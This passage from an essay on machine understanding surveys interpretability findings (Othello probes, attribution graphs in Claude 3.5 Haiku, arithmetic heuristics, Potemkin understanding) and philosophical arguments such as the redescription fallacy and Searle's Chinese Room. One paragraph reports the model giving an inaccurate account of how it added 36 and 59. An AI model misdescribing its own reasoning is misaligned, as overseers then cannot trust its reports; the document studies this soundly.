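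To test whether the network uses this board, Li and colleagues altered the network's activity until their probe's output indicated that one disc had changed colour. The network's predictions then tended to fit the altered board, although the list of moves had not changed. As *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) notes, some of the altered boards could not arise in any real game, so the network can't have been recalling what usually follows them.

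Later checks mostly support the finding. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compared the probes with simple summaries of the moves that ignore every change of colour, and concluded that the evidence for an internal board is strongest in the "mine" and "yours" version. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) repeated the experiment with seven language models, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, and reported up to 99% accuracy in matching the models' internal activity to the board.

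Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, studied how the network represents the game's rules as well as the board. Probes could distinguish legal moves from illegal ones and identify three kinds of violation. But the total probability the network gives to illegal moves grows during a game, reaching 7.1% by move 58, though its top choice is nearly always legal. They have not yet tested whether changing the activity that marks a violation would change the network's moves.

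Keyon Vafa and colleagues found a much less favourable result when they studied a version trained on real championship games. That network could accept a move after one opening and reject it after another that led to the same board. When the researchers replaced even a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones, most of its games became invalid. Li and colleagues had only about 140,000 championship games, far fewer than their random ones, and strong players' games also cover a narrower range of positions. The training games can therefore determine whether the same architecture learns a usable model of the board or little more than habits.

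*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) cites evidence that even the better network also relies on brittle shortcuts, and treats its internal board as only a partial explanation of its behaviour. People often cite the Othello experiments as proof that language models build "world models", and the AI researcher Andrew Ng has drawn a qualified conclusion about understanding from them. *Map Users and Mapmakers* accepts that the network acquired a representation of the board and uses it to predict moves. Concluding that language models understand the world in general would require further evidence, since these experiments cover only a game played on 64 squares.

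### Circuits in a commercial language model

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. They trained a transcoder, a replacement for part of the model that does roughly the same computation with features that are easier to interpret. They then calculated how strongly each feature contributed to later ones and drew the strongest contributions in a diagram called an attribution graph.

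Queloz and Beckmann (2026) discuss a medical example in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*. The prompt described a woman 30 weeks pregnant with abdominal pain, a headache, high blood pressure and mildly abnormal liver tests, and asked which other symptom a doctor should ask about. The model suggested visual disturbances, which are a sign of preeclampsia, a dangerous condition of pregnancy that the prompt did not name. According to the graph, the symptoms activated features for preeclampsia, which activated features for its other symptoms. When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features, the model instead suggested asking about reduced appetite, which fits a rival diagnosis involving the bile ducts. A model that linked the words of the prompt directly to "visual disturbances" would not have changed its answer like this.

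In a shorter prompt, the researchers asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for naming a capital to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, the answer became "Sacramento". The model therefore combines two facts, but the graph also shows a direct shortcut from Dallas to Austin. Researchers couldn't have told from the answer alone whether the model reasoned in two steps, used a memorised association or did both.

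*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that when the model writes a rhyming couplet, features for possible rhyme words become active at the end of the first line, before it has written any of the second. In one couplet, the model followed a first line ending in "grab it" with a second ending in "rabbit". When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature at the end of the first line, the model wrote a different second line that ended in "habit". A network whose only task is to produce the next token can thus prepare for a word several tokens away. This is planning in a limited sense, since it covers only a single line.

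To add 36 and 59, the model used two routes in parallel. One estimated the sum at around 92, and the other used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to work out that the sum ended in 5. Numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, so an estimate that is off by less than 5 is enough to identify 95. The multiplication program that combined a last digit with a rough estimate failed because its estimates were too rough. In this addition, similar rules are accurate enough to produce an exact answer, so finding a rule of thumb inside a network does not show that the whole procedure is unsound.

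When researchers asked the model how it got 95, however, its answer described the school method of adding the ones and carrying, which it had not used. A model's explanations of its own steps are therefore poor evidence about its algorithm.

Attribution graphs have serious limits. They reconstruct the model only approximately, and the part they miss appears in the graph as unexplained error. Anthropic's researchers reported that the method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Each graph also covers only one prompt. Kelly objects that such findings are local, and compares a catalogue of circuits to a list of engine parts, which does not explain how the engine works.

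Queloz and Beckmann report a 2026 study by Sheridan Feucht and colleagues that found more general machinery in Llama 3.1 8B, an openly available model from Meta. To answer questions such as "What month is eight months after June?", the model converts June to 6, adds 8 to get 14 in the same small circuit that it uses for ordinary sums, and only later subtracts 12 to get 2, for February, rather than using a circle with twelve positions. The circuit consists of 28 neurons in one layer, and it handles weekdays and hours as well as months. Like the network that learned addition modulo 113, it uses several circles at once, with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. On the circle with period 5, the number 14 has the same position as 4, 9 and 19, and the other circles distinguish them.

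Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Haiku date from 2024, and today's leading models are far more capable. Queloz and Beckmann treat the older findings as proof that transformers can form such structures. They expect that larger models can too, but it is still unknown whether a particular new model has done so for a particular task.

### Narrow rules and missing laws

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin et al., 2025) argues that language models such as Llama 3 do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics" rather than a general algorithm. Each heuristic applies only to a restricted range of numbers. One neuron might raise the probability of answers between 150 and 180, for example, while another responds when the second number is even. No single heuristic gives the answer, but many together often make the right one the most likely. If too few heuristics cover a problem, the model gets it wrong.

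This seems to contradict the study of Llama 3.1, which found a compact circuit for addition, but the two results may be partly compatible. A neuron that responds whenever an answer ends in 5 looks like a narrow rule when studied alone, but it also marks a position on a circle of period 10. Whether a set of such neurons amounts to a method depends on how many numbers they cover and how well they fit together. Neither study shows that the model reliably adds numbers of every length. A person who has mastered the school method would not need a separate rule for each range of numbers.

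Networks sometimes rely on shortcuts that have nothing to do with the task. In a 2025 experiment that Queloz and Beckmann describe, Leon Eshuijs and colleagues trained GPT-2 to judge whether film reviews were positive or negative. The model did this reliably, but partly by relying on the names of actors who tended to appear in good or bad reviews. When the researchers swapped a name for one with the opposite association, the model's judgment often flipped, a weakness that its high test score had not revealed.

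In 2024, Vafa and colleagues looked for the same weakness in a transformer they had trained on taxi journeys in Manhattan, written as lists of turns. The turns it predicted were almost always legal. But when they reconstructed the street map that its routes implied, some streets ran in impossible directions. The model also did much worse when they forced the taxi to turn away from its destination three-quarters of the time. They concluded that the model was very far from recovering the true map.

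Queloz and Beckmann dispute this conclusion, citing forthcoming work on the same model by Pierre Beckmann, Matthieu Queloz and André Freitas. They report recovering an accurate map from the model's activity. On long journeys and forced detours, the model represented the taxi's position on this map too weakly, so the wrong intersection could become active. If that is right, the model had a good map but sometimes failed to track the taxi's position on it. This explains the errors better than the routes alone could, though other researchers have yet to test it. Even if it is correct, a passenger could not rely on the model to find the way after a detour.

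In 2025 Vafa and colleagues turned to the motion of planets. They trained a transformer on simulated orbits, and it predicted future positions very accurately. In Newton's theory, the force between two bodies with masses m₁ and m₂ at a distance r is

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where G is a constant. The researchers gave the network some further training to output these forces, on the assumption that this would be easy if it already used Newton's law or something equivalent. The forces it produced were wrong. When a program searched for formulas that fitted them, it found expressions unlike Newton's, and different ones for different samples of solar systems.

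The network had still learned something about orbits. Johannes Kepler described the shape and timing of planetary orbits decades before Newton explained them by a force, so predicting them accurately does not require the concept of force. But Newton's law also covers falling apples and tides, and a network that has only learned the shapes of orbits can't extend what it has learned to them. The experiment is indirect, since it measures what the network learns easily in further training and does not trace the circuit behind its original predictions.

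Marina Mancoridis and colleagues (2025) describe a different kind of failure, which they call "Potemkin understanding" after the fake villages that a Russian minister supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. But when asked to complete a poem whose first line ended in "out", it ended the third line with "soft". When asked whether the two words rhyme, it correctly said no. A person who can explain a rhyme scheme and spot a bad rhyme can normally supply a good one, and exams that test understanding with a few questions rely on such connections.

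This evidence comes from answers alone, so we can't tell whether GPT-4o lacked a mechanism for rhyming or had one that failed to affect the poem. Queloz and Beckmann cite studies of a circuit that correctly judges whether a syllogism is valid. Other parts of the model respond to whether the sentences are plausible, and can outweigh this circuit. The model is then less likely to accept a valid argument about apples being institutions than one about apples being fruits. In a study of bracket balancing, researchers raised a model's accuracy from about zero to nearly 100% by strengthening its reliable mechanisms.

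### Three accounts of what the networks understand

Beckmann and Queloz, whose paper appeared in the journal *Philosophical Studies* in 2026, propose a graded account of machine understanding. They start from the idea that understanding something means grasping how its parts are connected, and distinguish three levels:

- **Conceptual understanding:** the model has a feature that links different descriptions of the same thing, as with the Golden Gate Bridge.
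- **State-of-the-world understanding:** the model connects features into facts, such as that Michael Jordan plays basketball, and keeps track of changes.
- **Principled understanding:** the model replaces a collection of memorised facts with a compact circuit that captures the rule behind them.

Beckmann and Queloz's account fits the favourable findings well. The Othello network tracks a changing board, and the network that learned modular addition replaced its table with a rule. Their account also allows for shortcuts, because they expect these to exist alongside better mechanisms and recommend asking which mechanisms handle a given task. On this account, the orbit network would have some lower-level understanding of planetary motion but would lack the principle. However, a tiny network that has learned only addition modulo 113 reaches the top level, so a higher level does not mean more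 understanding overall.

The rhyme example is harder for this account. GPT-4o can state the rule and recognise a violation, which suggests that it has the relevant concepts and facts, yet it breaks the rule in its own poem. The three levels classify the structures a model contains, but they do not settle how much understanding to credit it with when those structures fail to guide what it does.

Freeborn proposes an alternative with a lower threshold, which is that a network has some understanding of a property if its internal model captures a real pattern. A pattern is real if it allows a shorter description of the data than a complete list and supports predictions clearly better than chance. Freeborn agrees with critics that a neural network is a sophisticated curve fitter. A common type of network divides its inputs into regions and applies a linear formula in each. But the fitted curve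 may capture a real pattern, and on this view, the better it does so over a wide range of conditions, the more the network understands.

Freeborn also proposes the "Fractured Understanding Hypothesis", which predicts that networks will often use variables that do not match the natural ones, and that their competence will usually be spread over many locally reliable pieces. The contrary findings fit this prediction closely. The orbit network predicts positions without a usable notion of force, and the heuristics in Llama 3 each work over a limited range. Because Freeborn assesses understanding one property at a time, we can say that the orbit network understands where planets will go but not the forces that move them.

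The low threshold is a problem in the film review example. Actors' names predict the verdicts better than chance, and a short list of names is simpler than a list of reviews, yet nobody would say that a model using the names understands what the reviewers thought. Freeborn can reply that understanding also requires a stable connection between the internal model and its target, and that the link between actors and opinions is accidental. That seems right, but then whether a model understands depends heavily on how stable the connection has to be. Freeborn leaves language models for separate treatment, since one would first have to ask whether they understand language and then whether this gives them any understanding of the world.

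Queloz and Beckmann's 2026 paper revises their earlier account. They object to the word "fractured" because it suggests that a unified understanding has broken apart. They call language models "polyphonic", like music with several independent voices, because many mechanisms of uneven quality contribute to each output. In one study they cite, twenty separate searches of GPT-2 found several circuits that could each perform the same task but shared few connections. It may therefore be a mistake to look for a single place where a model understands something.

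Queloz and Beckmann define a model as understanding what it is doing in a given case if its output comes from "sound circuitry", meaning mechanisms whose structure matches the task-relevant parts of the subject closely enough to make the answers reliable. This circuitry must be present in the model, active, correctly applied and in control of the output. They distinguish the depth of a model's understanding, which is how accurate and general the circuitry is, from its hold, which is how reliably the circuitry determines what the model does. The circuit for syllogisms has some depth but a weak hold.

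This distinction fits the mixed findings better than the other two accounts do. It explains how a model with a good method could still fail, and how two crude routes could combine into a sound one for 36 + 59. But it also lets defenders excuse any failure by saying that good circuitry was present but happened not to take effect. That excuse deserves credit only when someone has found the circuitry. Researchers report finding it for the syllogisms and the taxi map, but not for the forces between planets or GPT-4o's rhyme.

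Queloz and Beckmann also argue that we can't avoid the question of understanding by speaking only of mathematics or pattern matching. A doctor who consults a model about an unusual case needs to know whether its diagnosis depends on the causes of the disease or on superficial features of the wording. If she calls the first "structure-tracking pattern-matching" and trusts it more, she has reintroduced the distinction between understanding and parroting under another name. The argument shows that we need some such distinction, but a critic who reserves the word "understanding" for conscious grasp can accept the distinction and call it something else.

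The "just a function" objection can't distinguish a network that mostly relies on stored answers from one that calculates them. The network that learned modular addition was the first kind after 1,400 training passes and the second kind after 14,000. At both points it had the same architecture, the formula p = f(x; θ) described it equally well, and it gave the right answer to every training pair. The later version also calculated thousands of sums that were not in its training data. If understanding depends at least partly on internal models, there is a better case that the later version understands modular addition, however narrow that understanding is.

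## Whether a low-level description rules out a mental one

The network that learned modular addition was multiplying matrices both before and after it learned to calculate. Some critics argue that matrix multiplication accounts for every word a language model writes, leaving nothing for beliefs, knowledge or understanding to explain. Deflationism is the view that all ascriptions of mental states to language models are mistaken, and inflationism is the view that at least some are warranted. To get from matrix multiplication to deflationism, critics need a premise about how low-level descriptions relate to mental ones.

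### The redescription fallacy

According to Millière and Buckner, critics commit the redescription fallacy when they deny that a system has some cognitive capacity simply because its operations can be explained in less abstract, more deflationary terms. For language models, those terms are usually statistics, linear algebra or next-token prediction. Millière and Buckner compare this to arguing that a piano can't produce harmony because it is a collection of hammers striking strings, or that a brain can't think because it is a collection of firing neurons. The description of the piano is accurate, but it fits a pianist's performance and random key presses equally well, because it leaves out which hammers strike and when.

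Millière and Buckner don't claim that every argument of this kind fails. They say it is valid if the critic also has evidence that a system so described is inherently unable to implement the capacity. The full argument would be:

1. All of the system's operations are of type L.
2. No system whose operations are all of type L can implement capacity C.
3. So the system does not have capacity C.

The fallacy is to assert premise 1 and go straight to the conclusion.

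The argument that a single forward pass can't track five cups through an arbitrarily long series of swaps shows that a low-level description can rule out an ability, if the conjecture behind the argument is true. But the argument relies on exact definitions of the operations and the task. Nobody has proved anything similar about understanding, and doing so would require a much more exact definition of the word.

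Exposing the fallacy does not show that any model has the capacity in question. Millière and Buckner say that what matters is whether the operations, when suitably organised, can implement the same processes or algorithms as the mind. Researchers have to study trained networks to find out. This standard may be stricter than necessary, since the Martians in Block's thought experiment would understand our journals with a psychology very different from ours.

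### Two conditions for explaining a mind away

A more cautious critic might accept that matrix multiplication could implement understanding, but say that we can explain what a model does without mentioning understanding, so we have no reason to believe the model understands. In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) distinguish this type of argument from arguments that a model's history or material makes understanding impossible. They say it succeeds only if the low-level explanation competes with the mental one, so that accepting the first requires rejecting the second, and is also the better explanation.

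The case of Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin in the early 1900s, meets both conditions. Hans seemed to answer sums by tapping his hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans was watching the questioner, who unknowingly moved slightly when the taps reached the right number. If Hans stopped because of this cue, he wasn't doing the sum, so the two explanations competed. Pfungst's was also better, because it predicted that Hans would fail when the questioner didn't know the answer, and he did. If Pfungst had said only that muscle contractions moved the hoof, he would have been right, but that would also be true of a horse that could count.

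Grzankowski and colleagues discuss a test that psychologists use with young children. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. The child has to say where Sally will look for it. The correct answer is the basket, because Sally falsely believes the marble is still there. Suppose a language model reads the story and answers "the basket". An inflationist might say that the model has some theory of mind, the ability to keep track of what others believe. A deflationist might reply that it only multiplied matrices.

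These explanations don't seem to compete. When the half adder works out 1 + 1, gate 4 outputs 0 because it receives two 1s, and also because the circuit is adding. Likewise, most people think a child's answer about Sally has both a neurological explanation and a psychological one. Grzankowski and colleagues conclude that the deflationist must either accept that the same reasoning debunks claims that humans have minds or explain why the two levels of explanation conflict only in language models.

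Some philosophers think the two levels conflict even in people. Suppose someone reaches for a glass of water. Events in the brain and muscles seem enough to cause the movement. If the desire for water is a further cause, the movement has two sufficient causes, like a window hit by two stones at once. It would be odd if every human action were like this, so perhaps we should drop the desire from the explanation. Grzankowski and colleagues point out that many philosophers would rather accept the double causes. Jerry Fodor, for example, wrote that if his wanting something isn't literally responsible for his reaching, "it's the end of the world". One could also deny that the desire is a separate cause, since brain events may realise it as logic gates realise addition. The argument isn't specific to neural networks, so a critic who accepts it would have to apply it to people too.

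### Whether matrix multiplication is the better explanation

If the explanations did compete, the deflationist could say that matrix multiplication is the simpler one because it adds no mental states. But simplicity decides between two explanations only if they are otherwise equally good, and Grzankowski and colleagues argue that matrix multiplication is much less informative. It would have explained the wrong answer, "the box", just as well.

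The theory-of-mind explanation makes predictions about other tasks. *Large Language Models* (van Dijk, Kouwenhoven and colleagues, 2023) describes a task in which a child sees that a Smarties box contains a pencil and then must say what a friend who hasn't looked inside would expect to find. A model that can track Sally's belief should also be able to answer a written version of this question. Knowing that the model multiplies matrices gives us no reason to expect it to succeed or fail.

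This criticism applies to the slogan more than to the full low-level account. Anyone with a model's weights can calculate its probabilities for any prompt, and no mental description is nearly as accurate. But this requires running the model on each prompt, and the results don't explain why a model that succeeds at one task should also succeed at another. Van Dijk and colleagues think we ascribe mental states to each other partly because doing so lets us predict behaviour without following the underlying biology. A useful description may still be only shorthand. Saying that a thermostat "wants" the room to be warmer predicts what it will do, but few people who say this mean it literally.

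The deflationist might reply that the low-level account does make a prediction, namely that models will fail when the details of a story change. Tomer Ullman reported in 2023 that small changes to false-belief tasks could make the models of the time fail. For example, if the basket and the box are made of clear glass, Sally will see where the marble is when she returns, and a model that gives the standard answer, "the basket", will be wrong. Grzankowski and colleagues respond that this prediction comes from a different hypothesis, that the model relies on superficial pattern matching. The low-level description doesn't imply that hypothesis, because a network that tracks beliefs also multiplies matrices.

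| Explanation of "the basket" | Compatible with tracking Sally's belief? | Prediction for the glass containers |
|---|---|---|
| The model multiplies matrices | Yes | None |
| The model predicts the next token | Yes | None |
| The model matches the story to familiar wording | No, if this is all it does | Likely to answer "the basket" |
| The model tracks what Sally believes | Yes | Likely to answer "the box" |

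So the real rival to the theory-of-mind explanation is another claim about the model's algorithm. Deciding between them takes evidence, and a single failure may not be enough. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, people readily answer "two", although they know that it was Noah's Ark. This mistake doesn't show that they can't read. Success is also hard to interpret. Van Dijk and colleagues note that we know from our own experience what holding two conflicting beliefs is like, which helps us understand what the Smarties test measures in children. We have no such experience to help us interpret a model's answers.

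### What "brains are just chemistry" proves

A common reply to "it's just matrix multiplication" is that brains are just chemistry. Every process in a brain has a chemical description, and no single molecule understands English, but people do. The critic's reasoning would lead to the false conclusion that people don't understand English either, so a low-level description can't be enough to rule out understanding.

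The reply doesn't show that language models understand anything. A stomach is just chemistry too, and it doesn't understand anything. Weather forecasting programs do a great deal of arithmetic, and they don't seem to understand rain. The reply also doesn't show that networks and brains work in similar ways. Pianos and brains can both be described in terms of small physical parts, but nobody thinks that makes them alike in any interesting sense.

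The sceptic's best answer is that we have independent grounds for believing other people have minds. Each of us knows from our own case that a human being can think and feel. Other people have bodies and brains like ours, and they act as we do in similar situations. Learning that their brains run on chemistry doesn't weaken these grounds. With a language model, we have little evidence except what it writes, and we know it learned to write from human text.

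This answer explains why someone can reasonably be more confident about people than about models. Grzankowski and colleagues accept that we have more evidence in the case of people, but they doubt that having skin or a circulatory system matters in principle. They quote the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, who imagines a lifelong pen-pal we have never met. We would infer that the pen-pal had a mind, so Harnad thinks it would be arbitrary to deny one to a machine that wrote equally good letters just because it was a machine. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because we already know that letters normally come from people, and that supports the inference before we read any.

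However, the sceptic's answer changes the argument, which now rests on a lack of evidence for a mind in the machine and no longer on the matrix multiplication. The answer also works better for some mental states than for others. Our own experience is central to our belief that other people feel pain. But a teacher judges whether a pupil understands long division by how the pupil solves new problems, without relying on the pupil's resemblance to the teacher. The independent grounds therefore matter less for functional understanding, because researchers can examine a model's performance and internal mechanisms directly.

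### "It only predicts the next token"

This version of the objection correctly describes a language model's output, since every forward pass ends in probabilities for the next token. It also correctly describes the goal of the first stage of training. But critics often treat it as a complete account of what the model does.

Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, warns that words like "knows" and "believes" encourage us to see language models as more human than they are. As van Dijk and colleagues summarise his view, someone who prompts a model with "The capital city of the Netherlands is" is really asking which word is likely to come next, given the statistical patterns in the training data. They reply that the model may get to "Amsterdam" by grouping words into phrases and representing a relation between the country and the city. Nobody explicitly trains it to do either,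 but both help it predict the next word. Van Dijk and colleagues say their argument doesn't require the model to "really" understand its input, so Shanahan could accept much of it and still recommend caution about the vocabulary.

Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, extend the charge of a redescription fallacy to this slogan. They say critics overlook the later stages of training and mistake the objective that shaped a system for a complete description of what the system does. The second point is stronger, because a model that has learned to give helpful answers still writes them one token at a time. Grzankowski and colleagues point out that predicting what follows "2 + 2 =" is an arithmetic task, and predicting the end of a syllogism about Socrates is a logical one. "Next-token prediction" covers a huge number of different tasks, some of which a network might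 learn to do by reasoning and others by recalling a phrase.

Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, ask why critics who want a hard-nosed description stop at next-token prediction. These critics could instead say that a model only crunches numbers and has nothing to do with words. They would naturally answer that engineers adjusted the number crunching until it predicted words well, so prediction is the model's function. But engineers then adjust many models further to answer questions and give advice, so by the same reasoning these are functions of those models too.

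Grzankowski, Downes and Forber illustrate this with two household products. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner, but when children started playing with it, the manufacturer added colours and moulds. WD-40 was designed to displace water, and although many people use it as a lubricant, the company has hardly changed the formula to make it lubricate better. They conclude that Play-Doh is a toy but WD-40 is not a lubricant. They think language models are like Play-Doh, because developers have optimised the models for their new uses.

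The argument is good as far as it goes, but a system's function doesn't settle whether it has a mind, as pocket calculators show.

A stronger argument is that a description that fits both of two models can't explain how they differ. A model trained to answer questions about baseball and one trained to give baking advice both predict the next token, yet the first can name pitchers from the 1970s and is not much use on how to whisk an egg. The difference comes from the training text, as a critic could point out, but the model no longer has that text when it answers, so a full explanation must also include what the model retained from it.

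Grzankowski, Downes and Forber compare the slogan to the "gene's eye view" in biology, which treats genes as the only units of natural selection. They say this view leaves out important facts about how genes work together. For example, some genetic elements spread by making extra copies of themselves even when this disrupts the rest of the genome, and to understand the conflict, biologists have to consider selection on the genome as well as on the element. Similarly, a model produces a paragraph one token at a time, but which token it produces depends on relations among many tokens. They conclude that language models are "token network mapping devices" as well as next-token predictors, but they leave open whether the models are sensitive to meaning, so a deflationist could accept all of this.

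### The analogy with evolution

Hussain and colleagues reply to the slogan with a deliberately silly comparison. Evolution favoured whatever helped our ancestors pass on their genes, so one could call humans "just next-child producers", but nobody would conclude that people can't think. Hussain and colleagues say the mistake is to assume that a simple objective must produce a simple system.

*Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, a February 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, develops the comparison with evolution. Someone working on a maths problem isn't thinking about reproduction, even though evolution shaped their brain, and a monk can use his evolved brain to choose celibacy. The post also describes Anthropic's research on how Claude predicts line breaks, which requires the model to track how many characters are already on the line. Claude represents the count as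 a position on a spiral-like curve in six dimensions, and compares it with other quantities by rotating such curves. The task is purely next-token prediction, but that description doesn't reveal the method.

The analogy with evolution shows that a simple objective doesn't rule out complex abilities. But it gives little reason to think that next-token prediction produces them, because evolution also produced organisms that lack them, such as mushrooms.

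Evolution and training differ in ways that a critic might consider important. Hussain and colleagues acknowledge that our ancestors competed for resources in an environment potentially richer than online text. This might have favoured intermediate goals that are better for developing cognition than any that next-token prediction encourages. They answer that people with goals wrote most of the training text, so a model could improve its predictions by representing those goals. This is plausible but has to be checked in particular models.

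Another difference is that evolution selects genes, while training sets a network's weights directly. The genome is far too small to contain a person's vocabulary or their mother's face, so people have to learn such things during their lives. Astral Codex Ten concedes that this difference makes the analogy slightly off, and suggests that the company that designs the model is a better counterpart to evolution. It instead compares next-token prediction to predictive processing, a theory on which the brain constantly predicts what the senses will detect and learns from its errors.

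Even if predictive processing is correct, the similarity between human minds and language models is limited. *LLMorphism* (2026), which examines the tendency to see human minds as language models, notes that the theory does not imply that people resemble these models or that human understanding is merely text generation. Predicting the feel of a falling cup is very different from predicting the word "cup". The theory is useful against a critic who thinks prediction and thought are incompatible, but it can't show that a model has learned to think.

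Another difference matters more for the question of feelings. Pretraining rewards a network for matching what people have written, including what they have written about their inner lives, while evolution didn't reward the first speakers for resembling an existing body of text.

### When the debunking explanation does compete

Suppose a model writes, "I feel lonely when nobody talks to me." If a person said this, it would be good evidence of loneliness. But human writing is full of such sentences, and a network trained to continue human writing would learn to produce them whether or not it felt anything. Grzankowski and colleagues accept that this training is plausibly a complete explanation of why the model wrote the sentence, and that it competes with the explanation that the model is conscious.

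A rule from probability theory makes the point more exact. Let R be the report and F the hypothesis that the model has feelings. Then

odds of F after R = odds of F before R × P(R given F) / P(R given not F)

If a model would report having feelings in 90% of suitable conversations whether or not it had them, the likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.9, or 1, and the report doesn't change the odds that the model has feelings. The report would be evidence of feelings only if having them made it more likely.

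Human text contains many correct sums, just as it contains reports of loneliness. A network can imitate those reports without being lonely, but it can't get thousands of new sums right just by sounding like someone who can add. It needs some procedure that produces the right answers, which is something like the ability itself. A model's training history can therefore explain away its reports of feelings without explaining away its skill at arithmetic.

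The same doubt applies when a model reports that it understands something. Claude 3.5 Haiku's mistaken account of how it added 36 and 59 also matched how people usually describe addition.

The debunking explanation removes one source of evidence for feelings, but it doesn't show that the model has none. A model's statement that it has no feelings is equally weak evidence, since it could have learned to say that from human text or from later training. People also learn words such as "lonely" from others, but we have grounds for believing in their feelings that don't depend on what they say, such as the fact that babies cry before they can speak.

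Grzankowski and colleagues are therefore cautious about ascribing consciousness, which they think is plausibly beyond current systems, but more willing to ascribe beliefs, because some accounts of belief are undemanding. On one account, based on Fodor's work, a belief is an internal state that represents something as being the case and has the right effects on what the system does. Critics may object that such a thin definition makes it trivial to find beliefs in a machine. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that the definition picks out a real mental kind, even if human belief involves more. Still, the bar is low enough that the Othello network may already have something like beliefs about the board, since it uses its internal record of the discs to predict moves.

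## Arguments that computation or text alone cannot produce understanding

A low-level description can count against understanding if a critic adds a good reason why nothing that fits the description could understand. Philosophers offered such reasons long before language models existed. Some of their arguments apply to every machine, while others apply only to computer programs, systems that learn from text, or particular architectures.

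### Leibniz's mill

In 1714 the philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz imagined a machine that could think, feel and perceive, enlarged until a visitor could walk into it as into a mill. He wrote that the visitor would find only "parts which work one upon another" and nothing that could explain a perception. He concluded that only a simple substance without parts can perceive, so no machine can.

The same argument applies to brains. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* points out that a visitor to an enlarged brain would at best see squirts of neurotransmitters. Leibniz could accept this, because he thought no arrangement of matter was enough for perception. But a critic who believes that brains understand and neural networks don't would have to identify a relevant difference between them.

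A visitor's failure to notice an ability inside Leibniz's mill is also weak evidence that the machine lacks it. A visitor to an enlarged half adder could easily miss that it adds, though the wiring would reveal it. Conscious experience is harder to infer from the wiring, because nobody knows what pattern of connections would indicate it. The mill therefore illustrates well why consciousness is puzzling, but it gives little reason to doubt functional understanding.

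The philosopher David Cole challenged the intuition by applying it to his own brain. He imagined that each of his neurons was conscious and aware of the chemicals reaching it. These neurons would find it implausible that together they produced someone who understood English, even though they did.

In 1961 Anatoly Mickevich published a story in which 1,400 mathematics students fill a stadium and spend four hours doing small calculations on binary numbers and passing the results to their neighbours. The next day they learn that they translated a sentence from Portuguese into Russian. The hero concludes that even a perfect simulation of thinking isn't thinking. The best-known argument for this conclusion, John Searle's Chinese room, imagines one person following rules instead of a stadium full of people.

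### The Chinese Room step by step

*Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980) responds to work by Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale, whose program answered questions about short stories. In one of Searle's examples, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. Asked whether the man ate it, people say no, although the story doesn't mention this. Schank's program could answer such questions using stored information about what normally happens in restaurants. Searle uses "strong AI" to mean the claim that a computer with the right program literally understands.

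To test this claim, Searle imagines doing the computer's job himself. He is locked in a room and can't read Chinese.

1. People outside give him a batch of Chinese writing. It contains the background information about restaurants, but he doesn't know this.
2. They give him a second batch, which is a story, and rules in English for matching its symbols with those in the first batch by their shapes.
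3. They give him a third batch, which contains questions about the story, and more English rules that tell him which Chinese symbols to send back.
4. The rules are so good, and he gets so quick at following them, that nobody outside can distinguish his answers from a native speaker's.
5. They also ask him about stories in English, and he answers those questions well because he understands them.

To people outside, the Chinese answers are as good as the English ones. Yet Searle doesn't understand a word of the Chinese, although he is running the program. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises the argument roughly like this:

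1. If strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese such that any system that runs it thereby comes to understand Chinese.
2. Searle could run the program without coming to understand Chinese.
3. So strong AI is false.

The Chinese Room argument applies to every program. Searle extends it to "any Turing machine simulation of human mental phenomena", and it doesn't depend on how complicated the rules are or whether they tell him to rewrite some of them as he goes along. He also has scratch paper, so the room has a memory. The argument therefore doesn't support the idea that a transformer in particular is too simple, is too fixed or has too little memory to understand. A critic who relies on it has replaced the "just a function" objection with a much broader claim, which would also apply to a program that simulated a whole brain.

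Searle's argument also goes further than Block's. Block faults Blockhead only for lacking the right kind of internal processing, so a better-organised machine might still be intelligent. Searle holds that no formal rules would be enough for understanding, because a person could follow them all and still not understand. The circuits researchers have found in trained networks would not change his mind, since he could carry out their steps too.

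Searle accepts that machines can think, because he regards brains as machines that do. He also allows that Martians might think with a different chemistry. But he holds that thought depends on physical causes like those in brains, and that running a program doesn't guarantee that those causes are present.

### Whether something other than the man understands

A common reply, which Searle calls the systems reply, is that the whole system may understand Chinese even though the man doesn't. The man does only the work of a processor, and the system also includes the rules, the stored symbols and the notes on scratch paper. Similarly, the half adder adds although none of its gates can.

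Searle answers by imagining that he memorises the rules and the stored symbols and does every calculation in his head. The whole system is now inside him, but he still doesn't know that the stories are about hamburgers. He concludes that the system doesn't understand them either.

John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, disputed this step in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980). He called the man Mr. Hyde and the conversational process in the man's head Dr. Jekyll. Everyone agrees that Hyde doesn't understand Chinese, but McCarthy contended that Jekyll does, provided the process meets certain other conditions.

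Cole supports this distinction by imagining that someone asks the room, in Chinese, how tall it is or what it ate for breakfast. The answers would not describe Searle or draw on his memories or opinions. If anyone understood the questions, it would be someone other than Searle, so his failure to understand is not evidence about that other mind.

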